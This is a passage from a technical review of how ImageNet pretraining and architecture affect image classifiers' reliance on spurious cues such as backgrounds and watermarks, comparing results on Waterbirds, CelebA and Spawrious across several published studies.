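| Background, VGG-11 | 8.2 | 20.1 | 11.9 | 22.8 | 30.3 | 7.5 |
| Gender, DeiT-Ti | 5.5 | 6.2 | 0.7 | 14.6 | 15.2 | 0.6 |
| Gender, ResNet-18 | 5.4 | 5.0 | −0.4 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 1.6 |
| Gender, VGG-11 | 5.0 | 4.9 | −0.1 | 15.3 | 14.2 | −1.1 |

Tsoy and Konstantinov did not train ConvNeXt-T from scratch on any dataset, and they couldn't get DeiT-Ti to train from scratch on Waterbirds. The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-T had the smallest increases of the four networks on Waterbirds, 2.9 and 10.1 points, but without a from-scratch version we can't tell how much of this is due to pretraining.

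Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shortcut learning is worse in networks trained from scratch than in pretrained ones. This holds for the watermark and the background, apart from one near tie, but not for gender in CelebA, where the two differ by at most 1.6 points, in either direction.

Whether the gap changes with correlation strength depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, a stronger correlation widens the gap for every network, often to about twice its size. On Waterbirds, the gap stays the same for ResNet-18 and shrinks for VGG-11. This may be partly because the datasets have different numbers of classes. A network that relies only on the cue is wrong on half of the clean images in Waterbirds but on nine tenths of them in CIFAR-10. At the higher strength, the from-scratch ResNet-18 was already wrong on 36.7% of the Waterbirds images, so its error could not rise much further.

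The results favour pretraining less when measured by the share of the damage it prevented. For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, this share fell from 68% at the lower correlation strength to 46% at the higher one, and for VGG-11 it fell from 59% to 25%. With the weak watermark, it barely changed for either network. Among the networks that pretraining clearly helped on CIFAR-10 or Waterbirds, the share was much larger at the higher strength only for DeiT-Ti with the weak watermark, where the damage was small. A growing gap in percentage points can therefore simply mean there was more damage to prevent.

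### Better recognition or less reliance on the cue

On clean data, the pretrained ResNet-18 had an error of 2.1% in recognising birds, compared with 7.1% for the one trained from scratch. The protection on Waterbirds could therefore come from a more reliable core feature, as in the two-feature calculation. CelebA fits this explanation because pretraining lowered ResNet-18's clean error there only from 6.3% to 5.9% and gave little or no protection.

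With VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, however, pretraining seems to have made the network less reliant on the cue without improving its recognition of the objects. In the weak-watermark experiment, its clean error was 6.9% with pretraining and 6.7% without. After training with the cue at the higher strength, its error was 29.2% with pretraining and 46.1% without. A possible reason is that ImageNet weights make the objects easier to extract than the weak watermark, a faint digit, so the network learns the objects first. The advantage was much smaller with the strong watermark, which would be easy to extract from any starting weights.

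Differences in training could also be responsible. Tsoy and Konstantinov fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 networks for 20 passes through the data and trained the from-scratch ones for 100. For the convolutional networks in these results, the learning rate was also 500 times lower in fine-tuning. Fewer passes and a lower learning rate keep a network closer to its starting point, which works only if that starting point is already useful. Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, changed the from-scratch increases for ResNet-18 and VGG-11 by no more than two points.

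Another experiment in the paper shows how much of the damage could be repaired in the last layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a network on biased images while a second last layer, attached to the same features, learned from clean versions of the images. They did this for DeiT-Ti with the strong watermark:

| | Damage removed by a clean last layer | Damage left in the features |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 15/16 | 64% | 1.9 points |
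| Fine-tuned, 127/128 | 81% | 2.7 points |
| From scratch, 15/16 | 71% | 6.6 points |
| From scratch, 127/128 | 75% | 11.2 points |

The second column is the remaining share of the error increases given above. Even when more than 99% of the training images fitted the cue, the fine-tuned network's features remained nearly as useful for recognising objects as those of a network trained on clean data. The from-scratch network's features deteriorated about four times as much. Pretraining thus protected the features better than it protected the classifier, whose error still rose by 14.1 points.

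CelebA is the only dataset in this comparison without an artificial cue, and the comparison includes no correlation strength below 94%. Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky also varied the correlation in CelebA, but mainly to study biases that come from the pretrained weights.

### Learning from a few counterexamples

Cohen-Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the bias in their tint experiment. The pretrained networks still had almost no effective robustness, except when 90% of the ImageNet pictures had the tint specific to their class, in which case it was higher.

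They suggest that this shift is close to out-of-support, because randomly tinted pictures are rare in the training data. Pretraining might then help a network extrapolate from the few it sees. Ten percent of ImageNet is still about 128,000 pictures, but that is only about 128 for each of its 1,000 classes. Waterbirds has 240 counterexamples for two classes, or an average of 120 per class. The main tint experiment has 640 randomly tinted pictures per class, so by this measure the exception is closer to Waterbirds than the main experiment is. The comparison is only approximate, since a network can use what it learns about one class to recognise another.

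The two-feature calculation offers another explanation. When the cue is weak, both networks rely on the core feature, and pretraining improves only ordinary accuracy, which effective robustness does not count. As the cue gets stronger, the from-scratch network switches to it first, so the pretrained network shows effective robustness. If this explanation is right, the effect should disappear at even higher strengths, where the pretrained network also switches to the cue.

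In their other in-support experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues also varied the share of the data that came from the less common classes. Effective robustness was slightly negative when that share was 10% or 15%. They give this result little weight because the from-scratch networks no longer lay close to a straight line, which makes the measure unreliable.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compare the tint result with a finding about language models from *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020). They summarise the finding as showing that pretraining can improve accuracy on texts where a spurious correlation no longer holds, because pretrained models generalise better from the few counterexamples in their training data.

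An image classifier could benefit in the same way. A network trained from scratch may just memorize the labels of the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. If the network already has good features for beaks and feet, it can correct its errors on those pictures by giving these features more weight, which would also help it classify new pictures.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat this as a limited benefit because it doesn't address the bias in the dataset itself. But at correlation strengths like 95%, this kind of generalisation could still prevent many mistakes. It would help less with fewer counterexamples, which may be why pretraining prevented a smaller share of the damage on Waterbirds when Tsoy and Konstantinov reduced their number from about 187 to 23. With no counterexamples, the model has nothing to generalise from, so any protection has to come from the starting weights alone.

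### Waterbirds at 95% and 100%

In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on Waterbirds with and without the 240 training images whose background doesn't match the bird type. Removing these images, only 5% of the training set, lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 33.4%. It also lowered accuracy over the whole test set, without the usual weighting, from 93.6% to 68.4%.

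Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, used transformers with weights from CLIP or SigLIP 2, both pretrained on captioned images. They fitted the last layer first and then fine-tuned the whole network. Liu and colleagues also report results for ordinary training at both correlation strengths.

| Worst-group accuracy after ordinary training | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Roder and Schweighofer, ImageNet weights | 74.9% | 33.4% |
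| Zaazou and Thomas, CLIP weights | 72.6% | 23.8% |
| Zaazou and Thomas, SigLIP 2 weights | 70.3% | 19.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | 64.9% | 46.4% |

The networks do badly at 100% correlation because of the backgrounds, not because they have too few birds to learn from. When Liu and colleagues removed the backgrounds from both the training and test images, worst-group accuracy was 85.6% with the 95% dataset and 83.0% with the 100% dataset.

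Starting weights can in principle protect a network at 100% correlation, but the CLIP results show how training can undo this protection. Before any training on Waterbirds, the CLIP network classified images using only text descriptions of the classes, and its worst-group accuracy was 51.3%. Fine-tuning at 100% correlation lowered this to 23.8%. Fitting only a new last layer lowered it to 24.5%, even though the features were unchanged. The background matched the class in every training image, so training did not penalize the last layer for using it.

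Zaazou and Thomas found the same effect in a second task, where the label is a person's gender and the background is a stereotypical setting such as a kitchen or a construction site. CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 48.3% without fine-tuning and 4.9% after fine-tuning on data in which gender and background were 100% correlated.

None of these comparisons includes a network identified as trained from scratch, so they don't measure how much the pretrained weights helped. But worst-group accuracy can't be lower than 0%, so ImageNet weights could have added at most 33.4 percentage points to Roder and Schweighofer's result at 100% correlation.

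### Correction methods on the same data

Methods designed to correct for a spurious cue can give much better results, but many of them depend on counterexamples. In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy on standard Waterbirds from 74.9% to 90.7%. Without counterexamples, it reached only 15.1%, less than half the accuracy of ordinary training. Group DRO's accuracy fell from 82.2% on standard Waterbirds to 27.6% without counterexamples. Neither method can give more weight to a group that has no images.

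The methods that still worked at 100% correlation had another source of information about which part of the image matters. Roder and Schweighofer marked the birds in 287 images, trained a second network to find the birds in the rest, and pasted the birds onto other backgrounds to create new counterexamples. Worst-group accuracy was about 92%. Liu and colleagues used CLIP to locate the bird in each image and trained their classifier to rely on it. Their worst-group accuracy was 84.4% at 95% correlation and 79.7% at 100% correlation.

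Zaazou and Thomas instead changed the pretraining. Before training on Waterbirds, they showed the network the same birds on many random backgrounds and trained it to produce the same features each time. They then froze the features and trained only a last layer on the biased data. With CLIP, worst-group accuracy was 92.1% when bird type matched background in 95% of the training images and 91.8% when it matched in all of them.

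As a control, they trained another CLIP network on the same pasted images, using ordinary training on the class labels. It scored 82.7% and 71.4%. Extra pretraining on images without the correlation therefore gave considerable protection without any special method, even when the correlation was 100%. But those images showed the target classes on random backgrounds, which provided the counterexamples missing from the Waterbirds training set. ImageNet mostly shows birds in their usual surroundings, so its weights can't be expected to protect a network as well.

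### Dogs on unfamiliar backgrounds

Waterbirds has only two classes, and its images are visibly pasted together. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) introduces a harder test that uses realistic pictures made by an image generator. Classifiers must distinguish four breeds of dog: bulldogs, dachshunds, Labradors and corgis. The spurious cue is the background, which can be a beach, desert, dirt road, jungle, mountain or snow.

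The benchmark has two kinds of task. In the one-to-one tasks, each breed appears on its own background in 97% of its images in one half of the training data and 87% in the other. The remaining images of all four breeds share one neutral background. The test images pair breeds with backgrounds in combinations that never occur in training, such as a bulldog on the Labrador's background. These tasks are therefore out-of-support, even though the average correlation strength is only 92%. The network has to learn something about the dogs to classify the images with the neutral background, but it never sees a training image in which the background suggests the wrong breed.

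In the many-to-many tasks, two breeds share two backgrounds and the other two breeds share two different ones. The pairs swap backgrounds in the test images. During training, the background narrows the choice to two breeds, so the network needs the dog's features only to distinguish between those two. The training images include no neutral backgrounds or counterexamples. A network that uses the background in this way will be wrong on every test image.

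Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on three versions of each task. The networks had an accuracy of 98% to 99% on new images drawn like the training set. With ordinary training, their accuracy on the test images was:

| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 72.2% | 77.5% |
| One-to-one, medium | 69.9% | 76.6% |
| One-to-one, hard | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 72.5% | 83.8% |
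| Many-to-many, medium | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 47.0% | 58.7% |

These networks clearly used more than the background, but ResNet-50 still lost between about 15 and 46 points. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breed classes, including Labradors and corgis, so the networks had been trained on very similar distinctions before fine-tuning. Lynch and colleagues found that networks often misclassified a dog as the breed that usually had that background in training.

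Correction methods helped only moderately in their experiments. For ResNet-50, the best method made the features of the different training sets more alike and raised average accuracy over the six tasks from 70.2% to 77.5%. In later tests by Liu and colleagues, ordinary training averaged 64.9% worst-group accuracy, and last-layer retraining and group DRO improved on that by less than four points. Liu and colleagues' own method, which uses CLIP to locate the dog, reached 82.9%.

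In the six tasks, ImageNet pretraining did not prevent large drops in accuracy when the test combinations were new. However, Lynch and colleagues did not train any networks from scratch, and a ResNet-50 trained that way might have lost far more accuracy.

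## How the effect varies with architecture

Lynch and colleagues compared two sizes of ResNet, but both started from ImageNet weights. Most comparisons of architectures have the same limitation. Researchers fine-tune several pretrained networks on the same biased data and rank them by worst-group accuracy, which identifies the most robust pretrained network. To find out which architecture gains most from pretraining, they would also have to train each one from random weights.

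The architecture with the highest worst-group accuracy after pretraining may not be the one that gains most from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pretraining raises worst-group accuracy from 60% to 80% for architecture A and from 20% to 70% for architecture B. A is more accurate after pretraining, but B gained 50 points and A only 20.

### Architectures tested from both starting points

No published study appears to train ResNet, DenseNet, ConvNeXt, Swin and MLP networks from both ImageNet weights and random weights on data with a known spurious cue. ResNet is the only one of the five with a direct comparison. For the other four, tests from one of the two starting points seem to be missing:

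| Design | From ImageNet weights | From random weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Several studies | Several studies |
| DenseNet | Chest X-rays | No published scores |
| ConvNeXt | Several studies | None |
| Swin | Several studies | None |
| MLP | None | Small networks only |

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* comes closest to testing how architecture changes the effect of pretraining. It compares ResNet-18, VGG-11 and the small transformer DeiT-Ti, and finds no stable ranking. At the higher correlation strength, which architecture gained most from pretraining depended on how visible the watermark was. DeiT-Ti gained most with the strong watermark but least with the weak one, which it hardly picked up even when trained from scratch.

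Pretraining also changed where each architecture encoded the cue. Tsoy and Konstantinov divided every network into six blocks and estimated how much each block contributed to encoding the strong watermark. In DeiT-Ti, pretraining shifted the encoding toward later blocks. The first block accounted for 24% when the network trained from scratch but only 1% when it started from ImageNet weights. In the convolutional networks, pretraining shifted the encoding toward earlier blocks. The fifth block's share fell from 33% to 16% in ResNet-18 and from 52% to 9% in VGG-11. A method that protects a pretrained network by freezing certain layers might therefore need to freeze different layers in different architectures.

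Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, also trained ViT and BiT networks from scratch. ViT is a transformer in which every image patch can attend to every other patch, and BiT is a family of convolutional networks based on ResNet. On Waterbirds, all six networks fitted the training set perfectly, but their worst-group accuracies were between 0.01% and 0.1%.

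With a baseline this low, the gain from pretraining is almost the same as the pretrained network's score. The largest ViT gained about 89 points and the largest BiT about 80, but these gains say little about protection from the cue if the from-scratch networks had barely learned to recognise birds. Their average accuracies suggest that they also failed in different ways. The BiT networks scored between 54% and 59%, close to the 50% that a network would get by reading only the background. The largest ViT scored 73%, closer to the 78% or so that it would get by calling every bird a landbird. (This assumes that the averages count every test image equally, as their low values suggest.)

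Li and colleagues trained ResNets from scratch and reached a worst-group accuracy of 32.2%, higher than Ghosal and Li's from-scratch baseline. Ghosal and Li's lower result may partly reflect training settings that suited pretrained networks better.

### The dispute over transformers

The dispute began with the first version of the same paper, by Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022). They thought transformers might be more vulnerable than convolutional networks, because transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images and may overfit more easily. To compare the two, they fine-tuned ViT and BiT networks on Waterbirds after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. This dataset (ImageNet-22k in Izmailov and colleagues' paper) has about ten times as many images as ImageNet-1k, by Ghosal, Ming and Li's count.

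The transformers had higher worst-group accuracy than the BiT models. The largest transformer, ViT-B/16, reached 89.3%, compared with 80.5% for the largest BiT, which has more than twice as many parameters. Between two networks of similar size, ViT-S/16 reached 85.5% and BiT-M-R50x1 reached 75.1%.

With ImageNet-1k weights, the order reversed, and transformers did worse than convolutional networks. The transformers in this test were DeiT networks, which have the same design as ViT but were trained on ImageNet-1k with different data augmentation. Their worst-group accuracies were between 41.8% and 46.7%, compared with 60.3% to 64.9% for BiT convolutional networks pretrained on the same dataset. Ghosal and colleagues concluded that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks after enough pretraining, but less robust without it.

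They also measured reliance on the background more directly. They pasted each of 11,788 birds onto both a water and a land background, and counted how often a correct answer stayed the same when the background changed. ViT-B/16 was consistent on 93.9% of pairs and the largest BiT on 92.9%. The transformer led by only one point on this measure, compared with nearly nine in worst-group accuracy. The smallest ViT was consistent on 77.6% of pairs, fewer than any BiT network pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

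Izmailov and colleagues found no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks across 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA. Their main counterexample to the claim about transformers was ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k and further trained on ImageNet-1k, which reached 88.9% on Waterbirds. Its result differed from ViT-B/16's by 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs, since ViT-B/16's standard deviation over three runs was nearly two points.

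This comparison has two weaknesses. ConvNeXt Large has roughly 200 million parameters and ViT-B/16 has only 86 million, so the convolutional network needed to be much larger to match it. Izmailov and colleagues also trained every network with the same default settings, which they acknowledge were poor for some of the ViTs. Better settings might have shown that transformers have an advantage.

The best model in their sweep also depended on the measure. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet-1k had the highest worst-group accuracy without last-layer retraining, at 51%. A much newer and larger ConvNeXt had higher ordinary accuracy (96.2%, compared with 95.45%) but lower worst-group accuracy. After last-layer retraining, ConvNeXt Large had the highest score.

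Ghosal and colleagues attributed ViT's robustness partly to attention. They found that patches all over the image attended most to the bird's beak, claws and feathers, and that robustness fell sharply when they restricted attention to nearby patches. But Swin limits attention to small windows by design. In the later version of the paper, the largest Swin still reached 87.5% after ImageNet-21k pretraining, close to ViT-B/16. Restricting attention may do more harm in a network designed without that restriction.

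### What a larger pretraining set changes

In the later version, Ghosal and Li replaced DeiT with DeiT-III, a nearly identical transformer with a newer pretraining recipe, and added Swin and ConvNeXt. They tested three sizes of each family on Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy from the largest network to the smallest:

| Family | Kind | ImageNet-1k weights | ImageNet-21k weights | Gain |
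|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | Transformer | 69.6%, 69.8%, 65.1% | 82.5%, 80.8%, 76.2% | 11–13 points |
| Swin | Transformer | 61.7%, 62.5%, 50.7% | 87.5%, 83.2%, 78.5% | 21–28 points |
| BiT | Convolutional | 60.3%, 64.9%, 63.5% | 80.5%, 77.5%, 75.1% | 12–20 points |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 66.1%, 67.6%, 63.2% | 76.7%, 74.2%, 69.6% | 6–11 points |

These results contradict the earlier claim that transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1k are less robust. DeiT-III has the best scores in the ImageNet-1k column and the smallest Swin has the worst. Ghosal and Li have dropped the claim and now say that both kinds of network are less robust when pretrained on the smaller dataset.

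A ranking of pretrained architectures can also reverse when the pretraining data changes. The largest Swin was 4.4 points behind the largest ConvNeXt with ImageNet-1k weights and 10.8 points ahead with ImageNet-21k weights. A study that compared one of these networks with ImageNet-21k weights to the other with ImageNet-1k weights could therefore find a large difference that had little to do with architecture.

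Swin gained most from the larger collection and ConvNeXt least, but we can't tell how much either gained from ImageNet-1k pretraining, because neither was trained from scratch. Some of the gain may come from the larger collection including many of the bird types in Waterbirds, so the gain might be smaller for a task without such overlap.

The gains were smaller on CelebA. Ghosal and Li used grey hair as the label instead of blond, and 80% of the grey-haired people were men. From the largest network to the smallest, switching from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k weights improved the DeiT-III transformers by 6.5, 4.2 and 2.9 points and the BiT convolutional networks by 1.5, 4.9 and 4.6 points. Only the largest transformer gained more than its convolutional counterpart, although Ghosal and Li conclude that transformers benefit more from a large pretraining set.

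*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) used a different test and found that larger pretraining sets helped several designs. It collected pictures that contain a spurious cue for an ImageNet class but not the object, and measured how well each network's confidence separated them from pictures of the class. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k improved the separation most clearly in ViT, ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2, another convolutional design. Networks such as Swin and BiT lost some of this advantage when they were trained further on ImageNet-1k. The pretraining data thus had similar effects in transformers and convolutional networks.

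### How the training recipe changes the ranking

The difference between DeiT and DeiT-III suggests that the pretraining recipe matters a lot. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, and their largest versions here have about 86 million parameters. Yet worst-group accuracy was 44.6% for DeiT and 69.6% for DeiT-III, a larger gap than the one between DeiT and BiT that led to the original claim. Small differences in design or fine-tuning might also have contributed.

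With ImageNet-21k pretraining, the advantage of small transformers over a similarly sized BiT also depends on the training recipe. ViT-S/16 scored 85.5%, about 10 points more than BiT, while DeiT-III-Small scored 76.2%, only about one point more.

*Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) also criticises the original comparison of BiT with ViT and DeiT as unfair because of how the networks were pretrained. Its own tests used networks with 20 to 30 million parameters, all pretrained on ImageNet-1k with up-to-date recipes and fine-tuned using the same hyperparameter search. Newer designs did better than older ones. The best transformer, Swin, and the best convolutional network, ConvNeXt-V2, both reached a worst-group accuracy of about 52% on Waterbirds, with no significant difference between them.

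This comparison of pretrained architectures is fairer than the earlier ones, but it still includes no networks trained from scratch, so architectures with equal scores after pretraining could have gained very different amounts from it.

Fine-tuning settings can also favour one architecture over another. Ghosal and Li tried several ways of altering the training images with DeiT-III-Small and BiT-M-R50x1, two models of similar size with ImageNet-21k weights. MixUp blends two images and their labels, while CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. RandAugment applies random changes such as rotations, and random erasing blanks out a rectangle.

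| Alteration during fine-tuning | DeiT-III-Small | BiT-M-R50x1 | Transformer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 76.2% | 75.1% | 1.1 points |
| MixUp | 79.6% | 62.8% | 16.8 points |
| CutMix | 77.6% | 40.8% | 36.8 points |
| RandAugment | 81.2% | 78.7% | 2.5 points |
| Random erasing | 72.5% | 75.9% | −3.4 points |

Researchers who added CutMix to both networks would have concluded that the transformer was far more robust, and those who added random erasing would have concluded the opposite. BiT may have done poorly with MixUp and CutMix because its 500 training steps were too few for such heavily altered images. Identical settings therefore don't guarantee a fair comparison. It is safer to search for good settings separately for each architecture, with the same budget for each.

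The learning rate can cause the same problem. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studied its effects in fully connected networks, several convolutional networks and Swin. Most networks trained at a constant learning rate until they fitted all the training data. Swin was an exception on Waterbirds and CelebA, where it started from ImageNet-1k weights and used a different optimiser. This made the Swin test more realistic, but a difference in results between Swin and the other networks could come from the pretrained weights, the optimiser or the architecture.

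### Learning from counterexamples

Ghosal and Li attribute ViT's success to large pretrained transformers generalising better from counterexamples. They tested this by removing some of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. ViT-S/16 had higher worst-group accuracy than BiT-M-R50x1 at every fraction removed, and BiT's fell to near chance when 90% were removed.

They also shrank the whole training set while keeping the correlation strength at 95%. For the two networks of similar size, worst-group accuracy fell as follows:

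| Share of Waterbirds used | Counterexamples | DeiT-III-Small | BiT-M-R50x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 240 | 76.2% | 75.1% |
| One quarter | 60 | 63.7% | 63.1% |
| One tenth | 25 | 54.9% | 49.3% |

The number of counterexamples clearly matters even when their share stays the same, though a smaller dataset also has fewer birds to learn from. The evidence that transformers have an advantage is weaker. The two networks were almost equal until only 25 counterexamples were left, and the 5.6-point gap at that size could depend on which images happened to remain. The clear advantage of ViT-S/16 in the first test may have come from its pretraining recipe.

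In a third test, Ghosal and Li froze the pretrained layers and fitted only a new last layer to the biased training data. ViT-B/16 and the largest BiT both reached 68.3% worst-group accuracy. Full fine-tuning raised ViT-B/16 to 89.3% and BiT to 80.5%, so the transformer's lead appeared only when the networks could adapt their features. They conclude that good pretrained features are not enough to explain ViT's robustness.

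The smaller networks complicate this conclusion. With frozen layers, the smallest ViT had a worst-group accuracy of 0.1%, compared with 62.1% for the smallest BiT. But the ViT's last layer receives only 192 features per image, compared with 2,048 for the BiT's. Even in the training set, the ViT classified only 13.2% of the worst group correctly, so it may have had too few features to fit the counterexamples. Comparing frozen networks can therefore favour designs that produce more features.

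### Larger versions of the same design

Ghosal and Li report that larger networks are more robust, but in their results this depends on the pretraining data. The largest network had the highest worst-group accuracy in all four families in the table above with ImageNet-21k weights, but in none of them with ImageNet-1k weights. It was also not the best in either of two further transformer families, which they tested only with ImageNet-1k weights. Most of these differences are small, but there is no sign in them that size alone helps.

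LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the benefit of larger networks also depends on class balance. They fine-tuned ResNet, Swin and ConvNeXt-V2 networks of different sizes from ImageNet-1k weights, with and without correcting the class imbalance in Waterbirds and CelebA. The ConvNeXt-V2 networks ranged from 3.4 million to 88 million parameters.

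Larger networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy when the classes were balanced with a suitable method. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, increasing size made little difference or lowered worst-group accuracy. Swin and ConvNeXt-V2 followed the same pattern. For ResNet, balancing increased the benefit of size on Waterbirds, but on CelebA it raised scores without changing the effect of size. Average accuracy rose with size whether or not the classes were balanced, so it would not have shown when larger networks failed to improve worst-group accuracy.

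The suitable way to balance classes depends on the dataset. One method discards images from the larger class until both classes are the same size. On Waterbirds, this cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, removing most of the counterexamples in that class. On CelebA, discarding faces without blond hair doesn't cause this problem, because women and men are almost equally common among those faces.

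Another method keeps all the images but shows the network those from the smaller class more often. With this method, worst-group accuracy on CelebA collapsed during long training. LaBonte and colleagues think the network memorised the few blond men because it saw them so often. Their own method discards some images from the larger class and then shows the smaller class more often. It reached 81.1% on Waterbirds with ConvNeXt-V2 Base.

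All these networks were pretrained. LaBonte and colleagues describe earlier work in which making ResNets wider lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, but they note that much of the earlier research trained small networks from scratch or fitted only a last layer. Pretraining might therefore change whether size helps or harms. To test this, researchers would have to train several sizes of the same architecture, both from scratch and from pretrained weights, using the same class-balancing method.

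A larger network can also depend relatively more on spurious parts of an image. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) measured how much accuracy 42 ImageNet classifiers lost when the core parts of an image were corrupted and when the spurious parts were. The smallest Swin lost 5.9 points when the core parts were corrupted and 0.7 when the spurious parts were. The largest lost 4.7 and 1.4, so it depended less on the core parts and more on the spurious ones. The target task was ImageNet itself, so the result may not apply to networks fine-tuned on something else.

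### Why similar networks get different scores

Even networks from one family can have very different worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

| Study | Network | Pretraining data | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* | Swin-Tiny | ImageNet-1k | 52.1% |
| Ghosal and Li | Swin-Tiny | ImageNet-1k | 50.7% |
| *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* | ConvNeXt-V2, 20–30 million parameters | ImageNet-1k | about 52% |
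| Ghosal and Li | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ImageNet-1k | 63.2% |
| Ghosal and Li | ConvNeXt-Base | ImageNet-1k | 66.1% |
| LaBonte and colleagues | ConvNeXt-V2 Base, balanced classes | ImageNet-1k | 81.1% |
| Izmailov and colleagues | ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet-1k | 88.9% |

The two Swin results agree, but the ConvNeXt results range from 52% to 89%. Network size and pretraining data explain part of this range. ConvNeXt-V2 is also a revised design with its own pretraining method, and only LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes.

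Another reason is that papers stop training at different points. Izmailov and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA, showing it both classes equally often. Its worst-group accuracy was 46.1% after the full 20 passes through the data, but 76.8% when they kept the version that did best on the worst group of the validation set. On Waterbirds, the same choice raised worst-group accuracy from 65.4% to 74.5%.

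Ghosal and Li found that longer training had the opposite effect when they fine-tuned ViT-S/16 on Waterbirds. Its average test accuracy stopped rising after about 30 passes, but its accuracy on counterexamples kept rising until about the 50th. Someone who stopped training when the average levelled off would therefore have underestimated how well this network could do on counterexamples.

Such training choices affect how well a network learns from the few images where bird and background disagree, while almost any reasonable training recipe handles the images where they agree. Differences of 10 or 20 points between papers are therefore weak evidence about architecture, even when both papers used ImageNet-1k weights.

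### Multilayer perceptrons

The evidence on MLPs comes from networks without ImageNet weights. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) added a small pattern to 1 to 100 training images from one class and tested how strongly the network associated the pattern with that class. The MLPs learned from small pictures of handwritten digits or clothing, and the standard version had two hidden layers of 256 units each.

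For one small pattern, only the MLP seemed able to learn the association from fewer than 100 altered images. A simple convolutional network needed slightly more, and ResNets and VGG16 did not learn it at all. The number of parameters can't explain the difference, because MLPs of different sizes behaved alike and the convolutional network was less susceptible than the smallest MLP despite having more parameters.

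A plausible explanation is that an MLP has a separate weight for every pixel, so it can easily detect a pattern that always appears in the same place. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere and often averages their outputs over the whole image, which weakens the signal from a tiny pattern. If this is right, MLPs' disadvantage might be smaller for a cue like the Waterbirds background, which covers most of the image and varies from picture to picture.

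The comparison with ResNet and VGG16 is less certain. The paper describes using the MLPs and the simple convolutional network for the digits and clothing, so the deeper networks were probably trained on other images. The cue was also far rarer than in Waterbirds, appearing in at most 100 images, and a network could classify the rest only by their content.

None of this shows whether pretraining would help an MLP. If MLPs trained from scratch pick up small cues more easily, pretraining has more room to reduce their reliance on those cues, but it may also be less able to do so. MLP-Mixer would be suitable for testing this because it can learn from ImageNet-sized images.

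### DenseNet

The main evidence on DenseNet comes from a single set of chest X-rays. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned a DenseNet-121 from ImageNet-1k weights to detect collapsed lungs, where chest drains were the spurious cue. Its AUC on the worst group, patients without a drain, was 68.8%. Fitting a new last layer raised this to 71.6%. Showing the network both classes equally often during training gave 71.3%, or 72.5% with a new last layer.

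Last-layer retraining helped DenseNet on X-rays far less than it helped ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. This doesn't show that DenseNet weights its features better, because the researchers could not balance the cue in the X-ray dataset, and other networks also improved little on it.

Izmailov and colleagues list a DenseNet-121 without pretraining among their models but give no separate score for it. They compared starting weights on the X-rays using ResNet-50, which gained four points from ImageNet pretraining. DenseNet might gain more or less than that, because its direct connections from early to later layers could preserve useful pretrained features but could also keep simple cues available.

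*ImageNet Performance No Panacea*, a newsletter article, describes a study that compared pretrained and randomly initialised versions of several architectures on another collection of chest X-rays. After fine-tuning, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not have higher average AUC on the X-rays. Comparing the two versions of each architecture can measure what it gains from pretraining, but the study tested them on ordinary X-rays. Testing them on patients without chest drains would begin to measure how much pretraining protects each architecture from relying on the cue.

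## Spurious cues that ImageNet weights bring with them

Comparing the accuracy of pretrained and from-scratch networks measures the overall effect of pretraining. The same weights may make a network less dependent on one cue and more dependent on another, and this comparison can hide both changes. The finding about yellow and human faces in *ModelDiff* is an example.

### Yellow patches and human faces

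Most tests for spurious cues start with a cue that the researchers already suspect. The method in *ModelDiff* can find differences between two training procedures without a suspected cue. It assumes that networks that use different features also depend on different training images.

1. Train a network on a random half of the training set and record how confidently it classifies each test image. Repeat this with many other random halves. For Waterbirds, the researchers trained 50,000 networks for each procedure.
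2. For each test image, fit a linear model that predicts this confidence from which training images were in the half. The result is a list of 4,795 weights, one for each training image. A large weight means that the training image strongly affects how networks classify the test image.
3. Compare the two procedures' lists for the same test image, and remove from each list the part that it shares with the other.
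4. Look for patterns that recur in the remainders, and collect the test images that fit each pattern best.
5. Guess which feature those images have in common. Then insert it into other test images and measure how much the predictions change.

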